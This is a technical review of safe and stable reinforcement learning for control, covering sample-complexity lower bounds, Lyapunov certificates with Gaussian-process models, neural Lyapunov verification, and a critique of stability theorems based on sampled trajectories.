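Some machines can't be reset, so the learner has to identify and stabilize them in one continuous run. Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, prove that for every learning algorithm there is a linear system on which the algorithm's cost exceeds that of the best policy in a reference class by an amount that grows at least exponentially with the size of the system. This holds even when there is no noise and the inputs can push the state in every direction.

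The state grows before the learner has enough information to control it. Suppose a system has 20 state variables and an input for each, and the matrix A can send each new direction of the state into another direction the learner hasn't seen, doubling the state's size. The learner has to choose its action before it sees where the state goes, so an opponent can always choose a sign for A's effect that the action doesn't counteract. After 20 such steps, the state is about a million times larger and the cost per step about 10¹² times larger.

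If the system could be reset, 20 one-step runs from different starting states would reveal the same matrix, and no run would more than double the size of the state, even without control. The start-up cost in this example therefore comes from having to learn in one run, not from the number of samples. Chen and Hazan also give an algorithm whose start-up cost is not much higher than the lower bound. It first applies large inputs to identify the system, which few operators would allow on a physical machine.

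### Chains of weakly coupled states

Even when the state doesn't grow exponentially, the data may contain very little information about how to stabilize the system. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) studies underactuated systems, which have fewer inputs than states. In its main example, the input acts on the last state of a chain. Each state passes its value, multiplied by a factor μ below 1, to the next one up, until the input's effect reaches the first state. Without any input, the first state keeps its value apart from random noise, so it neither grows nor returns to the target.

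The learner knows everything except the sign of the last link, which leads into the first state. A policy that stabilizes the system with one sign fails with the other, so the learner has to determine the sign. But by the time the input's effect reaches the first state, it has shrunk by a factor of μⁿ, where n is the number of states, and noise hides it.

For inputs with an average squared size of 1 and 90 per cent confidence, the theorem gives a minimum of about 158,000 samples when μ = 0.5 and n = 10, and 165 billion when n = 20. The minimum is inversely proportional to the average squared input size, so larger inputs reduce it if the motor can produce them. The bound depends just as much on the strength of the links. At μ = 0.9 it is below one sample even for n = 20.

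This example is hard to stabilize because it is hard to identify. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (Tsiamis and Pappas, 2021) shows that identification needs only polynomially many samples if inputs or noise directly excite every state. In the chain, the noise directly excites only the first state. Tsiamis and colleagues left open whether stabilization could still need exponentially many samples when noise directly excites every state.

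### Easy to identify but hard to stabilize

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, showed that it can. They consider a similar chain in which the first state, if left alone, grows by a factor above 2v + 1 at each step, where v is the strength of the links. Noise excites every state. The two possible systems differ only in whether the input also has a small direct effect on the first state.

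With a growth factor of 3 and v = 0.5, any linear policy that stabilizes the system without the direct effect must multiply the first state by more than 4ⁿ, because the control signal weakens along the chain. For ten states, this gain is over a million. With such a gain, even a tiny direct effect of the input destabilizes the system. No single linear policy of this kind stabilizes both systems if the direct effect is larger than 0.5ⁿ, or about 0.001 for ten states.

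A learner could easily estimate the direct effect to ordinary accuracy, but here the error must be exponentially small. With equal input and noise variances and 90 per cent confidence, a direct effect of about 0.002 requires at least about 630,000 samples. For 20 states the direct effect is even smaller, and the minimum rises to about 660 billion. Zeng and colleagues also ran simulations in which the direct effect was the only unknown, and the number of samples needed for a 90 per cent success rate still grew exponentially with the number of states.

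We think this example has limited practical relevance. A controller with a gain of a million would turn a sensor error of one millionth into an action of size 1, so even an engineer with a perfect model would struggle to control this plant. The first state also triples at every step, so a run of 630,000 steps is impossible unless something already stabilizes it. The theorem considers only the information in the data, not whether the machine could withstand the experiment.

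### When polynomial sample sizes are enough

All three lower bounds apply to any algorithm that learns from the permitted data, including one that fits a model and computes a controller from it, so they don't show that model-free learning is worse. They are also consistent with the bound for discount annealing, which is polynomial in T, because T can be exponential in the number of states. In the example with a growth factor of 3 and ten states, the first action alone adds more than 10¹² to the cost if the system starts at x₁ = 1 with every other state at zero.

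Tsiamis and colleagues give a condition that rules out exponential sample sizes for systems whose uncontrolled state doesn't grow exponentially. If the links through which the inputs reach the states are not too weak, the number of samples is at most exponential in the controllability index, which is the number of steps the inputs need to influence every direction of the state. The number of samples is therefore polynomial in the number of states if the index grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states. For example, a machine with 1,000 states has an index of 10 if 100 inputs each drive a chain of ten states, and an index of 1,000 if a single input drives all the states in one chain.

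The condition limits only the number of samples, not the control cost of collecting them. Chen and Hazan's bound on that cost holds even when the index is 1, so an operator whose system's state grows quickly also needs resets or an existing stabilizing controller to keep the start-up cost low.

Model-free methods need extra data because they estimate gradients again for each new policy. According to Zhang and colleagues, in a later analysis of discount annealing with full measurements, the number of runs grows with n²m for n states and m inputs. A variant that first finds the unstable directions reduces this to roughly n_u²m, where n_u is the number of those directions. For a system like the flexible arm, with 40 state variables and one unstable direction, this replaces n² = 1,600 with n_u² = 1.

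Model-based methods can use the same structure. In *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory*, Hu, Wierman and Qu (2022) identify only part of A before designing the controller. According to Zhang and colleagues, this method needs a number of samples proportional to n_u, all from one run.

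## Certifying a safe region for an inverted pendulum with a Gaussian process model

Discount annealing runs a machine many times under policies that do not stabilize it. If the baseline stabilizes at least a small region, an operator can avoid this by training only inside that region and enlarging it as data accumulate. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) does this for nonlinear systems with an uncertain model. It certifies a region of attraction with a Lyapunov function, and the learner collects data only inside that region.

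### Switching among controllers that share a Lyapunov function

An earlier method, from Perkins and Barto's *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2002), relied on a proof by hand instead of data. It lets a learner choose only among controllers that all lower the same Lyapunov function L. If every controller lowers L by at least Δ per step, the system reaches the target set within about L(x₀)/Δ steps, whichever controllers the learner picks. The guarantee therefore covers random exploration and failed training as well as the final policy.

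Their first test again used a simulated pendulum with a weak motor. L is the mechanical energy the pendulum still lacks, and once L reaches zero, the pendulum swings up to the balanced position without torque. The safest learner could choose only between two controllers, which both push in the direction of motion, one with full torque and the other with half. Three other learners had more freedom. The table gives times in seconds, and trials stopped after about 900 seconds.

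| Available controllers | Success in first ten tests | Mean time, first ten tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two that always add energy | 100% | 25.4 | 21.0 | 35.2 |
| The same two, plus constant torque either way | 96% | 70.7 | 19.8 | timed out |
| Constant torque either way | 82% | 222 | 19.5 | timed out |
| Constant torque either way, plus an LQR controller near upright | 50% | 584 | 18.7 | timed out |

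The full-torque controller on its own takes 24.8 seconds. The safest learner never failed, but it was slightly slower than this baseline at first, so the stability guarantee did not imply improvement. After training it was 15 per cent faster than the baseline, and the learner in the last row was 25 per cent faster. The restriction adds time because energy rises at a rate equal to torque times speed, and speed is low whenever the pendulum changes direction. Pushing against the motion to turn the pendulum round sooner is quicker, but it briefly lowers the energy, so neither safe controller does it.

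In their earlier report, Perkins and colleagues also proved that a system with an unrestricted learner eventually reaches the target if a stabilizing controller takes over at random with a fixed probability at each step. This holds because the stabilizing controller will at some point act for enough steps in a row, but in the worst case that can take very long. If the target is ten stabilizing steps away and the controller takes over on 20 per cent of steps, the chance of ten takeovers in a row is about one in ten million.

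The pendulum proofs use the exact equation of motion. With an uncertain model, the designer would have to show that L falls for every model in the uncertainty set.

### Predictions with error bands

Berkenkamp and colleagues split the dynamics into a known prior model, for example from physics, and an unknown model error. They learn the error with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted next state μ(x, u) and a standard deviation σ(x, u) for every state and action. A kernel function specifies how strongly the errors at two points are related. The standard deviation is small near the data and becomes large far from it, where the prediction returns to the prior model.

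The squared exponential kernel, a common choice, has a length scale, the distance over which the function changes noticeably. With a prior standard deviation of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, a single measurement lowers the model's standard deviation to 0.10 at the measured point. It is 0.48 half a length scale away, 0.80 one length scale away, and almost 1 three length scales away.

The theory requires a factor β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within βσ(x, u) of the prediction for all states and actions at once. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a known formula for β that requires a bound on the size and roughness of the model error. The uncertainty set consists of all dynamics that stay within βσ(x, u) of the prediction.

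### The decrease condition on a grid

The method starts from a Lyapunov function v and a policy π that stabilizes the system in some small set around the target. To certify a larger region, it has to show that v falls at every state in the set of all x with v(x) ≤ c. It does so by checking a stricter condition at grid points:

v(μ(x, u)) + L_v βσ(x, u) < v(x) − L_Δ τ, with u = π(x).

The terms have the following meanings:

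- v(μ(x, u)) is the predicted value of the Lyapunov function after one step.
- L_v βσ(x, u) allows for model error. L_v is the Lipschitz constant of v, so an error of βσ in the next state changes v by at most this amount.
- v(x) is the current value.
- L_Δ τ covers the states between grid points, where τ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point.

The constant in the last term is

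L_Δ = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v,

where L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. Moving a distance τ away from a grid point changes the action by at most L_π τ. The state and action together then change by at most (L_π + 1)τ, which changes the next state by at most L_f times as much and its Lyapunov value by at most L_v times as much again. The final L_v accounts for the change in v(x) itself. If the inequality holds at every grid point in the set, the whole set belongs to the region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ.

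We apply this to the plant x′ = 2x + u with actions between −1 and 1, the clipped halving policy and v(x) = |x|. The Lipschitz constants are L_v = 1, L_f = 2 and L_π = 1.5, so L_Δ = 6. A grid spacing of 0.01 gives τ = 0.005 and a margin of 0.03. If the model's predictions are correct but its error band has the same width everywhere, the inequality holds between the following limits.

| Error band βσ | Holds for \|x\| above | Holds for \|x\| below |
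| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.97 |

The true region of attraction extends to 1. As more data narrow the band, the outer limit approaches 1, and a finer grid would close the remaining gap. If the band is wider than about 0.3, the inequality fails everywhere.

The inequality cannot hold at the target, because v is zero there and cannot become negative. Berkenkamp and colleagues address this by assuming that the starting policy satisfies the condition in its initial set. If a new policy acts differently near the target, the designer needs a separate proof for that neighbourhood, such as one based on a linear approximation.

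### Updating the policy and collecting data

Ideally, each update would choose the policy that allows the largest c, but this is intractable. The practical algorithm instead lowers the estimated discounted cost by gradient descent, with a penalty for violating the decrease condition. It then fixes the new policy and computes the largest c for which the condition holds. If the certified region has shrunk, the operator can return to the previous policy. As with Dean and colleagues' robust controllers, the certificate remains valid even if the optimization stops early.

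Next, the algorithm chooses an informative measurement. An exploratory action doesn't have to lower v, but the whole error band of the next state must lie inside the certified region. In the example, suppose that region is |x| ≤ 0.9 and the error band is 0.05. At x = 0.5, any action from −1 to −0.15 is safe, while at x = 0.9 only actions from −1 to −0.95 are. Among the safe pairs of states and actions, the algorithm picks the one with the widest error band. It then drives the system to that state with the current policy, applies the action, and adds the result to the data.

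Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the algorithm never leaves the true region of attraction, with probability at least 1 − δ. After finitely many measurements, it also explores at least as much as a comparison method that knows the next value of v to within a chosen accuracy at every safe state-action pair. For a grid of one million state-action pairs, two state variables, measurement noise of 0.1, L_v = 1 and an accuracy of 0.1, the required number of measurements is about 350 million times a factor that grows with the amount of data.

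No theorem compares the new policy's cost with the starting policy's. The stricter inequality from policy iteration would provide that comparison. In that inequality, v is the baseline's true undiscounted cost, and it must fall at every step by at least the new policy's step cost.

This would need a much better model. An example is the plant x′ = 2x + u without a motor limit, with the baseline's cost 4.333x² as v and u = −1.618x as the new policy. The decrease condition holds for prediction errors up to 0.618|x|, but the stricter inequality holds only for errors up to 0.024|x|, about 25 times less. Proving that the new policy is stable is therefore much easier here than proving that it is no worse than the baseline, partly because the baseline is already close to optimal.

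### The simulated pendulum

The experiment used a simulated pendulum that has to balance upright. Its motor is too weak to recover from large angles, so the pendulum always falls if it leans past a certain point.

The prior model was a linear approximation that assumed too low a mass and no friction. The baseline was the optimal policy for this model. It performed poorly and was stable only in a small region, because a controller designed for a lighter pendulum pushes too weakly. The new policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each, and its estimated cost served as the candidate Lyapunov function. The grid check had to confirm this candidate because the cost was discounted.

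After 50 measurements, the certified region was clearly larger than the initial one and still lay inside the true region of attraction, which Berkenkamp and colleagues could compute from the simulator. The learned policy controlled the pendulum much better than the baseline, and the pendulum never fell during learning. They plot both improvements but give no numbers for the region's area or the control cost.

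In the experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 instead of using the theorem's value, because they considered the theoretical error bands too conservative. If the errors are normally distributed, such a band covers about 95 per cent of them at any one state, but the theorem requires a band that holds at all states simultaneously. The experiment therefore supports the method in practice, but its certificate is not guaranteed to hold with the stated probability of 1 − δ.

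### Where the assumptions can fail

The proof holds only if the kernel describes the model error correctly. If the designer chooses a length scale ten times too long, the computed standard deviation at a point half a true length scale from a measurement is 0.11 instead of 0.48. The error band there is then about four times too narrow, and the method may certify unsafe states. Sudden changes, such as when a gear tooth slips or a foot hits the ground, violate the smoothness assumption, and data from inside the certified region may not reveal such a change just outside it.

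The designer also has to know the Lipschitz constants. The proof is invalid if the estimates are too low, and the grid has to be finer if they are too high. Standard estimates for neural networks multiply the bounds for each layer and can be far too high. If the estimate of L_π in the example were 100 instead of 1.5, L_Δ would rise from 6 to 203. Keeping the same margin would then require a grid spacing 34 times smaller, which means more than 1,100 times as many points for a system with two state variables.

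A fixed Lyapunov function restricts the certified region to sets of the form v(x) ≤ c. The largest such set stops at the first state where the condition fails, even if the system is stable in most other directions. The theory also assumes deterministic dynamics and that the controller can measure the whole state, although measurements of the next state may be noisy.

### How the grid grows with dimension

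A pendulum has two state variables, and a rigid body that moves freely in space has twelve. With 100 grid points per axis and a computer that checks a million points per second, the time to compute one certificate grows with the number of state variables as follows.

| State variables | Grid points | Time for one check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | 100 million | 100 seconds |
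| 6 | 1 trillion | 12 days |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | 317 years |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 3.2 million years |

The number of grid points needed grows even faster than this because the proof measures distance by adding up the differences along all axes. At a fixed spacing, τ is therefore five times larger with ten variables than with two. Restoring the original margin would take 500 points per axis, or about 10²⁷ in total. The checks can run offline, and Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest an adaptive grid for larger systems, but a uniform grid is practical only up to about four or five variables.

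### Solvers instead of grids

Later methods replaced the grid with solvers that search a continuous region for violations. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) trains a controller and a neural network Lyapunov function together, starting from an LQR controller. A learner first reduces violations of the Lyapunov conditions at sampled states. The solver dReal then searches the whole region for a state that violates them. If it finds one, that state is added to the training data and learning continues.

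The solver may report a false violation because it works with a small numerical tolerance, but this only adds an unnecessary training sample. If it reports that no violation exists, that result is a proof. A low training loss doesn't prove this, because violations can lie between the samples.

Chang and colleagues applied the method to four systems with two to six state variables and reported regions of attraction 300 to 600 per cent larger than for LQR. The solver took about 760 times as long for a double pendulum with four variables as for a single pendulum with two. It was faster for a hovering fan with six variables than for the double pendulum, so solving time depends on more than the number of variables. For both the double pendulum and the fan, they slightly relaxed the Lyapunov conditions to avoid numerical problems, which weakens the certificates.

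The solver also skips a ball around the target, where the decrease becomes too small to check numerically. For the single pendulum, the ball has a radius of 0.2, which includes a motionless pendulum leaning by up to 11 degrees. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) covers the region near the target with a separate mathematical bound and uses a solver only farther out.

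A different kind of verifier computes bounds on a network's output over a whole box of states. For the halving policy on the box from 0.4 to 0.6, simple interval arithmetic puts 2x between 0.8 and 1.2 and −1.5x between −0.9 and −0.6, so the next state lies between −0.1 and 0.6. This doesn't prove a decrease from every state in the box. Splitting the box at 0.5 proves it for the upper half, and splitting the lower half once more proves it for the rest. The proof needs only three boxes and no Lipschitz constant.

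Modern verifiers use linear bounds, which take into account that both terms depend on the same x. In this example they give the exact range, 0.2 to 0.3, without splitting. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, verifiers can also split a problem according to whether a unit in the network is active, and process many subproblems in parallel on graphics processors. The search ends when every subproblem passes or one yields a counterexample.

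*Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) still described high-dimensional systems as a significant challenge, both for generating training data and for verification. According to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), interval methods often give useless bounds on large regions, and solvers such as dReal do not scale well. The paper proposes bounds that also use the function's derivatives, which take more computation per box but need fewer boxes. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), dReal certified a controller that holds an iron ball at a fixed height in a system with three state variables.

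Chang and colleagues' certificates do not allow for model error, because the solver checks the equations that the designer supplies. The 2025 work on probabilistic regions allows for random disturbances, which is different from not knowing the dynamics. In principle, a solver could check Berkenkamp and colleagues' inequality, including the term L_v βσ, without a grid margin. But it would have to handle the formulas for μ and σ, which become longer with every measurement.

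### Exploring without resets

In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues kept the Gaussian process but replaced the certified region with planning. Their method computes error bands for whole predicted trajectories and requires each plan to end in a set where safe actions are known to exist. They tested it on a simulated pendulum and a cart-pole.

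*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) adds guarantees about what the learner will eventually achieve in a single run without resets. Its planner considers every dynamics model within the error bands. Under all of these models, a plan must respect the limits on states and actions and return to a known safe set. Under at least one, it must also pass through a state where the dynamics are uncertain. If the real system follows that model, the learner reaches the uncertain state and takes a measurement there. If it doesn't, the deviation shows that the model was wrong.

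The earlier plant x′ = ax + u, with a between 1.6 and 2.4, illustrates this. Let the safe set be |x| ≤ 0.5, with actions between −1 and 1. From x = 0.4, the action −0.34 leads to a state between 0.30 and 0.62, depending on a. The controller can return the system to the safe set from any of these states in one step, so the plan is safe. The planner may optimistically assume that the action reaches 0.62, outside the safe set. If a is 2, the system reaches only 0.46, but without noise this one observation determines a exactly.

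Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the system stays within its limits throughout and the learner achieves close to the highest possible reward after a finite time. This also bounds how far the learner can finally fall short of a baseline, which Berkenkamp and colleagues' theorems do not. The learner is compared only with policies that stay at least a small distance inside the limits and that it can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. Reward is counted over a finite planning horizon.

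The proof again assumes that the designer has chosen the right kernel and knows a limit on how rough the dynamics are. Prajapat and colleagues demonstrate the method on car racing and drone flight with aerodynamic effects. Safety in these tasks means staying within limits and being able to return to the safe set, so the theorem does not require the closed loop to converge to a target.

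## Lyapunov functions trained from sampled trajectories

The grid check in Berkenkamp and colleagues' method needs a dynamics model to predict the next state at points the system has never visited. A model-free learner has only a set of recorded transitions, so it can check whether a candidate Lyapunov function L decreased over each one. But a stability proof requires L to decrease at all of the infinitely many states in a region.

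Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee*, proposed replacing these infinitely many conditions with a single one, which requires L to fall only on average over the states the policy visits.

### One inequality for all states

In the 2020 paper, the cost c(x) is the expected distance between the next state and the target. The closed loop is "stable in mean cost" if the expected cost converges to zero from every start in some region. According to the main theorem, this holds if L lies between two positive multiples of c and

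average of [ L(x′) − L(x) ] ≤ −α₃ × average of c(x),

where α₃ is positive and both averages run over all the steps of infinitely long trajectories. The theorem assumes that the state settles into a unique long-run distribution and that every state in the region can occur as a starting state.

The algorithm, Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC), trains L as a neural network that predicts the sum of future costs. It trains the policy with a penalty for violating the inequality on recorded transitions, and the penalty's weight grows as long as the violation persists. The update shifts the policy toward actions that lower L at the next state. Since L predicts future cost, an ordinary actor-critic algorithm does much the same, so LAC could perform well even if the theorem guaranteed nothing.

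Han and colleagues compared LAC with soft actor-critic on five simulated robots and on simulated gene networks, where the policy controls the concentration of a protein. They trained each algorithm ten times per task. The two had similar costs on four of the robots, but on the gene networks soft actor-critic sometimes let the concentration diverge or keep oscillating. LAC's policies brought the concentration to the reference from all 20 starting points tested. On the cart-pole, the pole also fell less often after a push under LAC's policies than under soft actor-critic's policies or an LQR controller. *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023) presents a later algorithm that keeps the learned Lyapunov function and also adjusts parameters of the constraint during training.

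### A theorem for finite data

Because infinitely long trajectories can't be recorded, Han and colleagues published a version in 2026 for M trajectories of T steps each. It concerns mean square stability and uses the clipped cost c(x) = min(‖x‖², c̄).

The theorem keeps the earlier assumptions and adds one about how fast the distribution of states, P_t at step t, approaches its long-run limit q. For some exponent η between 0 and 1 and every T,

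‖P₁ − q‖₁ + … + ‖P_T − q‖₁ ≤ 2T^η,

where ‖·‖₁ is the L1 distance. (The paper writes this exponent as γ, which it also uses for the discount factor.) The theorem then has three conditions:

- α₁c(x) ≤ L(x) ≤ α₂c(x) at every state, for some positive α₁ and α₂.
- The average of L(xₜ₊₁) − L(xₜ) + α₃c(xₜ) over all MT recorded steps is at most −ε, for some positive ε and α₃.
- T ≥ (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−η)), where b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)c̄.

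If all three hold, the theorem says that the closed loop is mean square stable with probability at least

1 − exp( −2M [ (ε − 2b₁T^(η−1)) / b₂ ]² ), where b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)c̄.

The proof bounds two errors. Stopping after T steps changes the expected average by at most 2b₁T^(η−1). Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error from having only M trajectories, because it limits how far the mean of independent bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value.

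### L-REINFORCE on the cart-pole

The accompanying algorithm, L-REINFORCE, extends REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that makes actions more likely if low costs follow them. L-REINFORCE weights each action by α₃ times the later costs plus the value of L at the end of the trajectory. This final term accounts for some of the cost that would follow a short trajectory. The algorithm retrains L after each policy update and stops when the second condition holds.

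In the test, the policy pushes the cart with a force of −10, 0 or 10 newtons. The cart starts up to one metre from the target position, with the pole nearly upright. Both algorithms used 20 trajectories of 250 steps for each update. In the plotted trajectories, L-REINFORCE brought the cart to the target with the pole upright from several starts. Under REINFORCE, the cart did not settle at the target and the pole kept oscillating.

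Han and colleagues also plot the theorem's probability for this controller and report that it rises sharply once T satisfies the third condition.

### Two conditions that cannot both hold

We checked whether a data set can satisfy the theorem's conditions. The calculation is ours, but its main step also appears in the paper's derivation of the policy gradient.

Add up the changes in L along one trajectory. As in the performance difference lemma, the intermediate values cancel, so the sum telescopes:

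[ L(x₂) − L(x₁) ] + … + [ L(x_{T+1}) − L(x_T) ] = L(x_{T+1}) − L(x₁).

L is never negative and never exceeds α₂c̄, so this total is at least −α₂c̄. The terms α₃c(xₜ) can only raise it. The average over all recorded steps is therefore at least −α₂c̄/T, and the second condition requires

ε ≤ α₂c̄/T.

The third condition, rearranged, requires

ε ≥ (α₂ + α₃)c̄ × T^η/T.

Since α₃ is positive and T^η is at least 1, the lower limit always exceeds the upper limit. No system, policy or data set can satisfy both conditions, so the theorem never applies.

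The table shows the two limits for the paper's c̄ = 1,000 and α₃ = 0.005, with η = 0.5 as an example. It uses α₂ = 0.01, the smallest value allowed by the paper's definition of L as a squared network output plus 0.01c(x).

| T | Largest ε under the second condition | Smallest ε under the third condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.015 |

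Longer trajectories make the mismatch worse. With the paper's ε of 0.0001, the third condition requires at least 150,000 steps for any η, and 22.5 billion for η = 0.5, but the experiment used 250. The proof needs ε to be above 2b₁T^(η−1), which is twice the stated limit. Below that value, the bracketed term in the probability formula is negative, but the formula squares it, which hides the sign.

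Even without the third condition and the error from finite T, the probability could still be at most 1 − exp(−M/(2T²)), because ε is at most α₂c̄/T. For 20 trajectories of 250 steps, this bound is about 0.016 per cent. A probability of 90 per cent would take about 288,000 trajectories of that length.

These conditions come from the preprint. Han and colleagues also published the paper in *Automatica* in 2026, and that version's abstract makes the same claims.

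### Why an average decrease does not show stability

The 2020 theorem already has the underlying problem. If a state is drawn from the long-run distribution, the next state has the same distribution, so the average of L doesn't change over the step. The same is true of any bounded function, whether the closed loop converges to the target, cycles or wanders. The 2020 inequality can therefore hold only if the long-run average cost is zero, which is nearly what the theorem is meant to prove. L adds nothing to the argument, since any multiple of c would work equally well.

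With finite data, the average can be negative, but only because L is lower at the end of the trajectories than at the start. Rearranged, the second condition says that, averaged over trajectories,

α₃ × (total cost over T steps) + L(x_{T+1}) + εT ≤ L(x₁).

Han and colleagues rightly warn that return is a poor test of stability, but this inequality itself bounds the cost of the first T steps.

An unstable closed loop can easily meet that limit. Suppose one state variable starts at 1 and halves at every step, another starts at 0.001 and grows by 1 per cent per step, and L is the sum of their squares. Over 250 steps, L falls from 1 to about 0.0001. With α₃ = 0.005, the average in the second condition is about −0.004, which is 40 times the decrease that the paper's ε requires. The growing variable is only 0.012 after 250 steps, but it reaches 21 after 1,000.

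The sampled trajectories can also miss starting states that lead to failure. If 20 trajectories from random starts all converge, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the share of starts that lead to failure is still 14 per cent. More trajectories lower this bound but never bring it to zero. The 2020 proof also infers that trajectories converge from every start because they converge on average, but an average, like return, is unaffected by failures that have probability zero.

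The 2026 theorem's extra assumption also excludes ordinary stable systems. Under the halving policy, a state that starts away from zero keeps getting closer to zero but never reaches it. The L1 distance between its distribution and the limiting distribution, which puts all the probability on zero, therefore stays at 2, and the assumption fails for every T above 1. Randomness causes a similar problem for the cart-pole policy, which gives each of the three forces a positive probability in every state. Even at the target, the policy sometimes pushes the cart away, so the expected squared distance cannot converge to zero unless the operator switches off the randomness after training.

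*A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and Osokin, 2021) identifies a problem in another stability proof for actor-critic learning. The proof covers a popular design that adds a term to the controller to compensate for neural network errors. The paper also gives a counterexample to the control scheme.

### Assumptions that would make samples sufficient

Samples can certify stability if the designer knows something that links unvisited states to visited ones, such as a limit on how sharply the closed loop can change. Suppose the halving policy is running and the designer knows nothing about the dynamics except that the target is a fixed point and that one step can at most double the distance between two states. With L(x) = |x|, the one-step change in L then differs between two states by at most three times the distance between them. A recorded transition from 0.6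 to 0.3 lowers L by 0.3, so L must fall from every state between 0.5 and 0.7.

Seven well-placed transitions on each side of the target are enough to show that L falls wherever |x| is between 0.1 and 1. When |x| is below 0.1, the known limit keeps the next state within 0.2 of the target. Every trajectory that starts within 1 of the target therefore ends up within 0.2 of it and stays there.

This argument relies on checking each transition separately and on data that cover the whole region, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as with a grid. Noise increases the number further, because the learner has to estimate the average next state at each point. With a dynamics model and a bound on its error, the designer could check unvisited states directly.

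The result in this example is practical stability, meaning the state reaches a small neighbourhood of the target and stays there. *A reinforcement learning method with closed-loop stability guarantee* (2020) proves it for an actor-critic controller under similar assumptions. The designer specifies how far from the target the system may start and how close it must finish, and the controller must act often enough for the proof to hold. The theorem also assumes that the controller can satisfy its constraints at every step. de Priester and Sanfelice (2026), in *Intrinsic Closed-Loop Practical Asymptotic Stability in Discrete-Time Reinforcement Learning*, also work with practical stability and consider exact convergence practically impossible to guarantee for neural networks.

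### Learning a Lyapunov function from old data

Methods that train L directly on the Lyapunov conditions usually need fresh data after every policy update, because an old transition shows how L changed under an old policy. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by making L depend on the state and the action. For each recorded transition, the method compares L at the recorded state and action with L at the next state and the action that the current policy would take there.

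The loss penalizes negative values of L, a nonzero value at the target, and any transition on which L does not fall at least as fast as a chosen rate. The policy's objective is the usual one plus a penalty when L does not fall fast enough.

On a simulated pendulum with a weak motor, a version based on soft actor-critic earned the highest reward of five algorithms over ten random seeds and needed the fewest steps to reach it. In the sample trajectory, it settled closest to upright. Its learned L still rose at some states along the simulated trajectories, but at fewer states than the functions learned by LAC and by an earlier method that needs fresh data.

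The paper proposes two ways to obtain a stability certificate. The first is to show that the loss is zero once the minimum rate of decrease is removed. This does not establish stability because a function that is zero everywhere also has zero loss, and the loss covers only the recorded transitions. The second uses a theorem that allows L to rise in small regions, but the paper does not verify the theorem's conditions for the pendulum. The experiment is therefore evidence that the Lyapunov penalty helps learning, but the pendulum has no stability certificate.

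### Rewards built from a known Lyapunov function

If the designer already knows a suitable function, the learner doesn't have to find one. A control Lyapunov function W is positive away from the target, and at every state some action lowers it. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, assume that some controller lowers W by at least a fraction λ per step. They then define the step cost as

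βW(x) + ρ × max(0, W(x′) − (1 − λ)W(x)),

where β and ρ are positive weights. The second term penalizes any step on which W shrinks too slowly.

With this cost, the optimal policy is stable near the target for every discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Under the known controller, the penalty is zero and W shrinks by λ per step, so the optimal discounted cost J* is at most βW(x)/(1 − γ(1 − λ)). The step cost is at least βW(x), and hence at least (1 − γ(1 − λ))J*(x). Subtracting it from J*(x) leaves γJ*(x′), which gives

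J*(x′) ≤ (1 − λ)J*(x).

The optimal cost is therefore a Lyapunov function. This argument also holds without the penalty on slow decreases (ρ = 0). It relies on the cost being proportional to W and including no penalty on actions.

In practice, the reward also penalizes the action, and the theorem then needs another condition. One example is the plant x′ = 2x + u with W = x², the halving policy as the known controller, and a cost close to x² + wu² near the target. The condition holds for w below about 33 when γ = 0.99, but only for w below 0.037 when γ = 0.1. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which the optimal policy was unstable with w = 1 and γ = 0.1.

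Olkin and colleagues trained a policy with PPO to bring a simple moving mass to rest at a target, and the trajectories from 2,000 starts stayed within the theoretical bound. With the same kind of reward, a Unitree G1 humanoid learned to track a walking gait. But the theorems apply to the optimal policy, which PPO is not guaranteed to find. By a corollary, the state converges to a neighbourhood of the target if the learned policy's action is within a fixed distance of the optimal action at every state. Without further assumptions, finite training data cannot establish that a neural network meets this condition. Olkin and colleagues leave the effects of random actions during training, the choice of network and the impact of the robot's feet with the ground to future work.

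### How far a stable policy may be from optimal

Westenbroek and colleagues give a condition in terms of cost. Let Q(x) be the part of the step cost that depends on the state, and suppose the optimal discounted cost is at most C × Q(x) at every state. A policy is stable if its discounted cost exceeds the optimum by at most δ × Q(x) at every state, and

C + δ < 1/(1 − γ).

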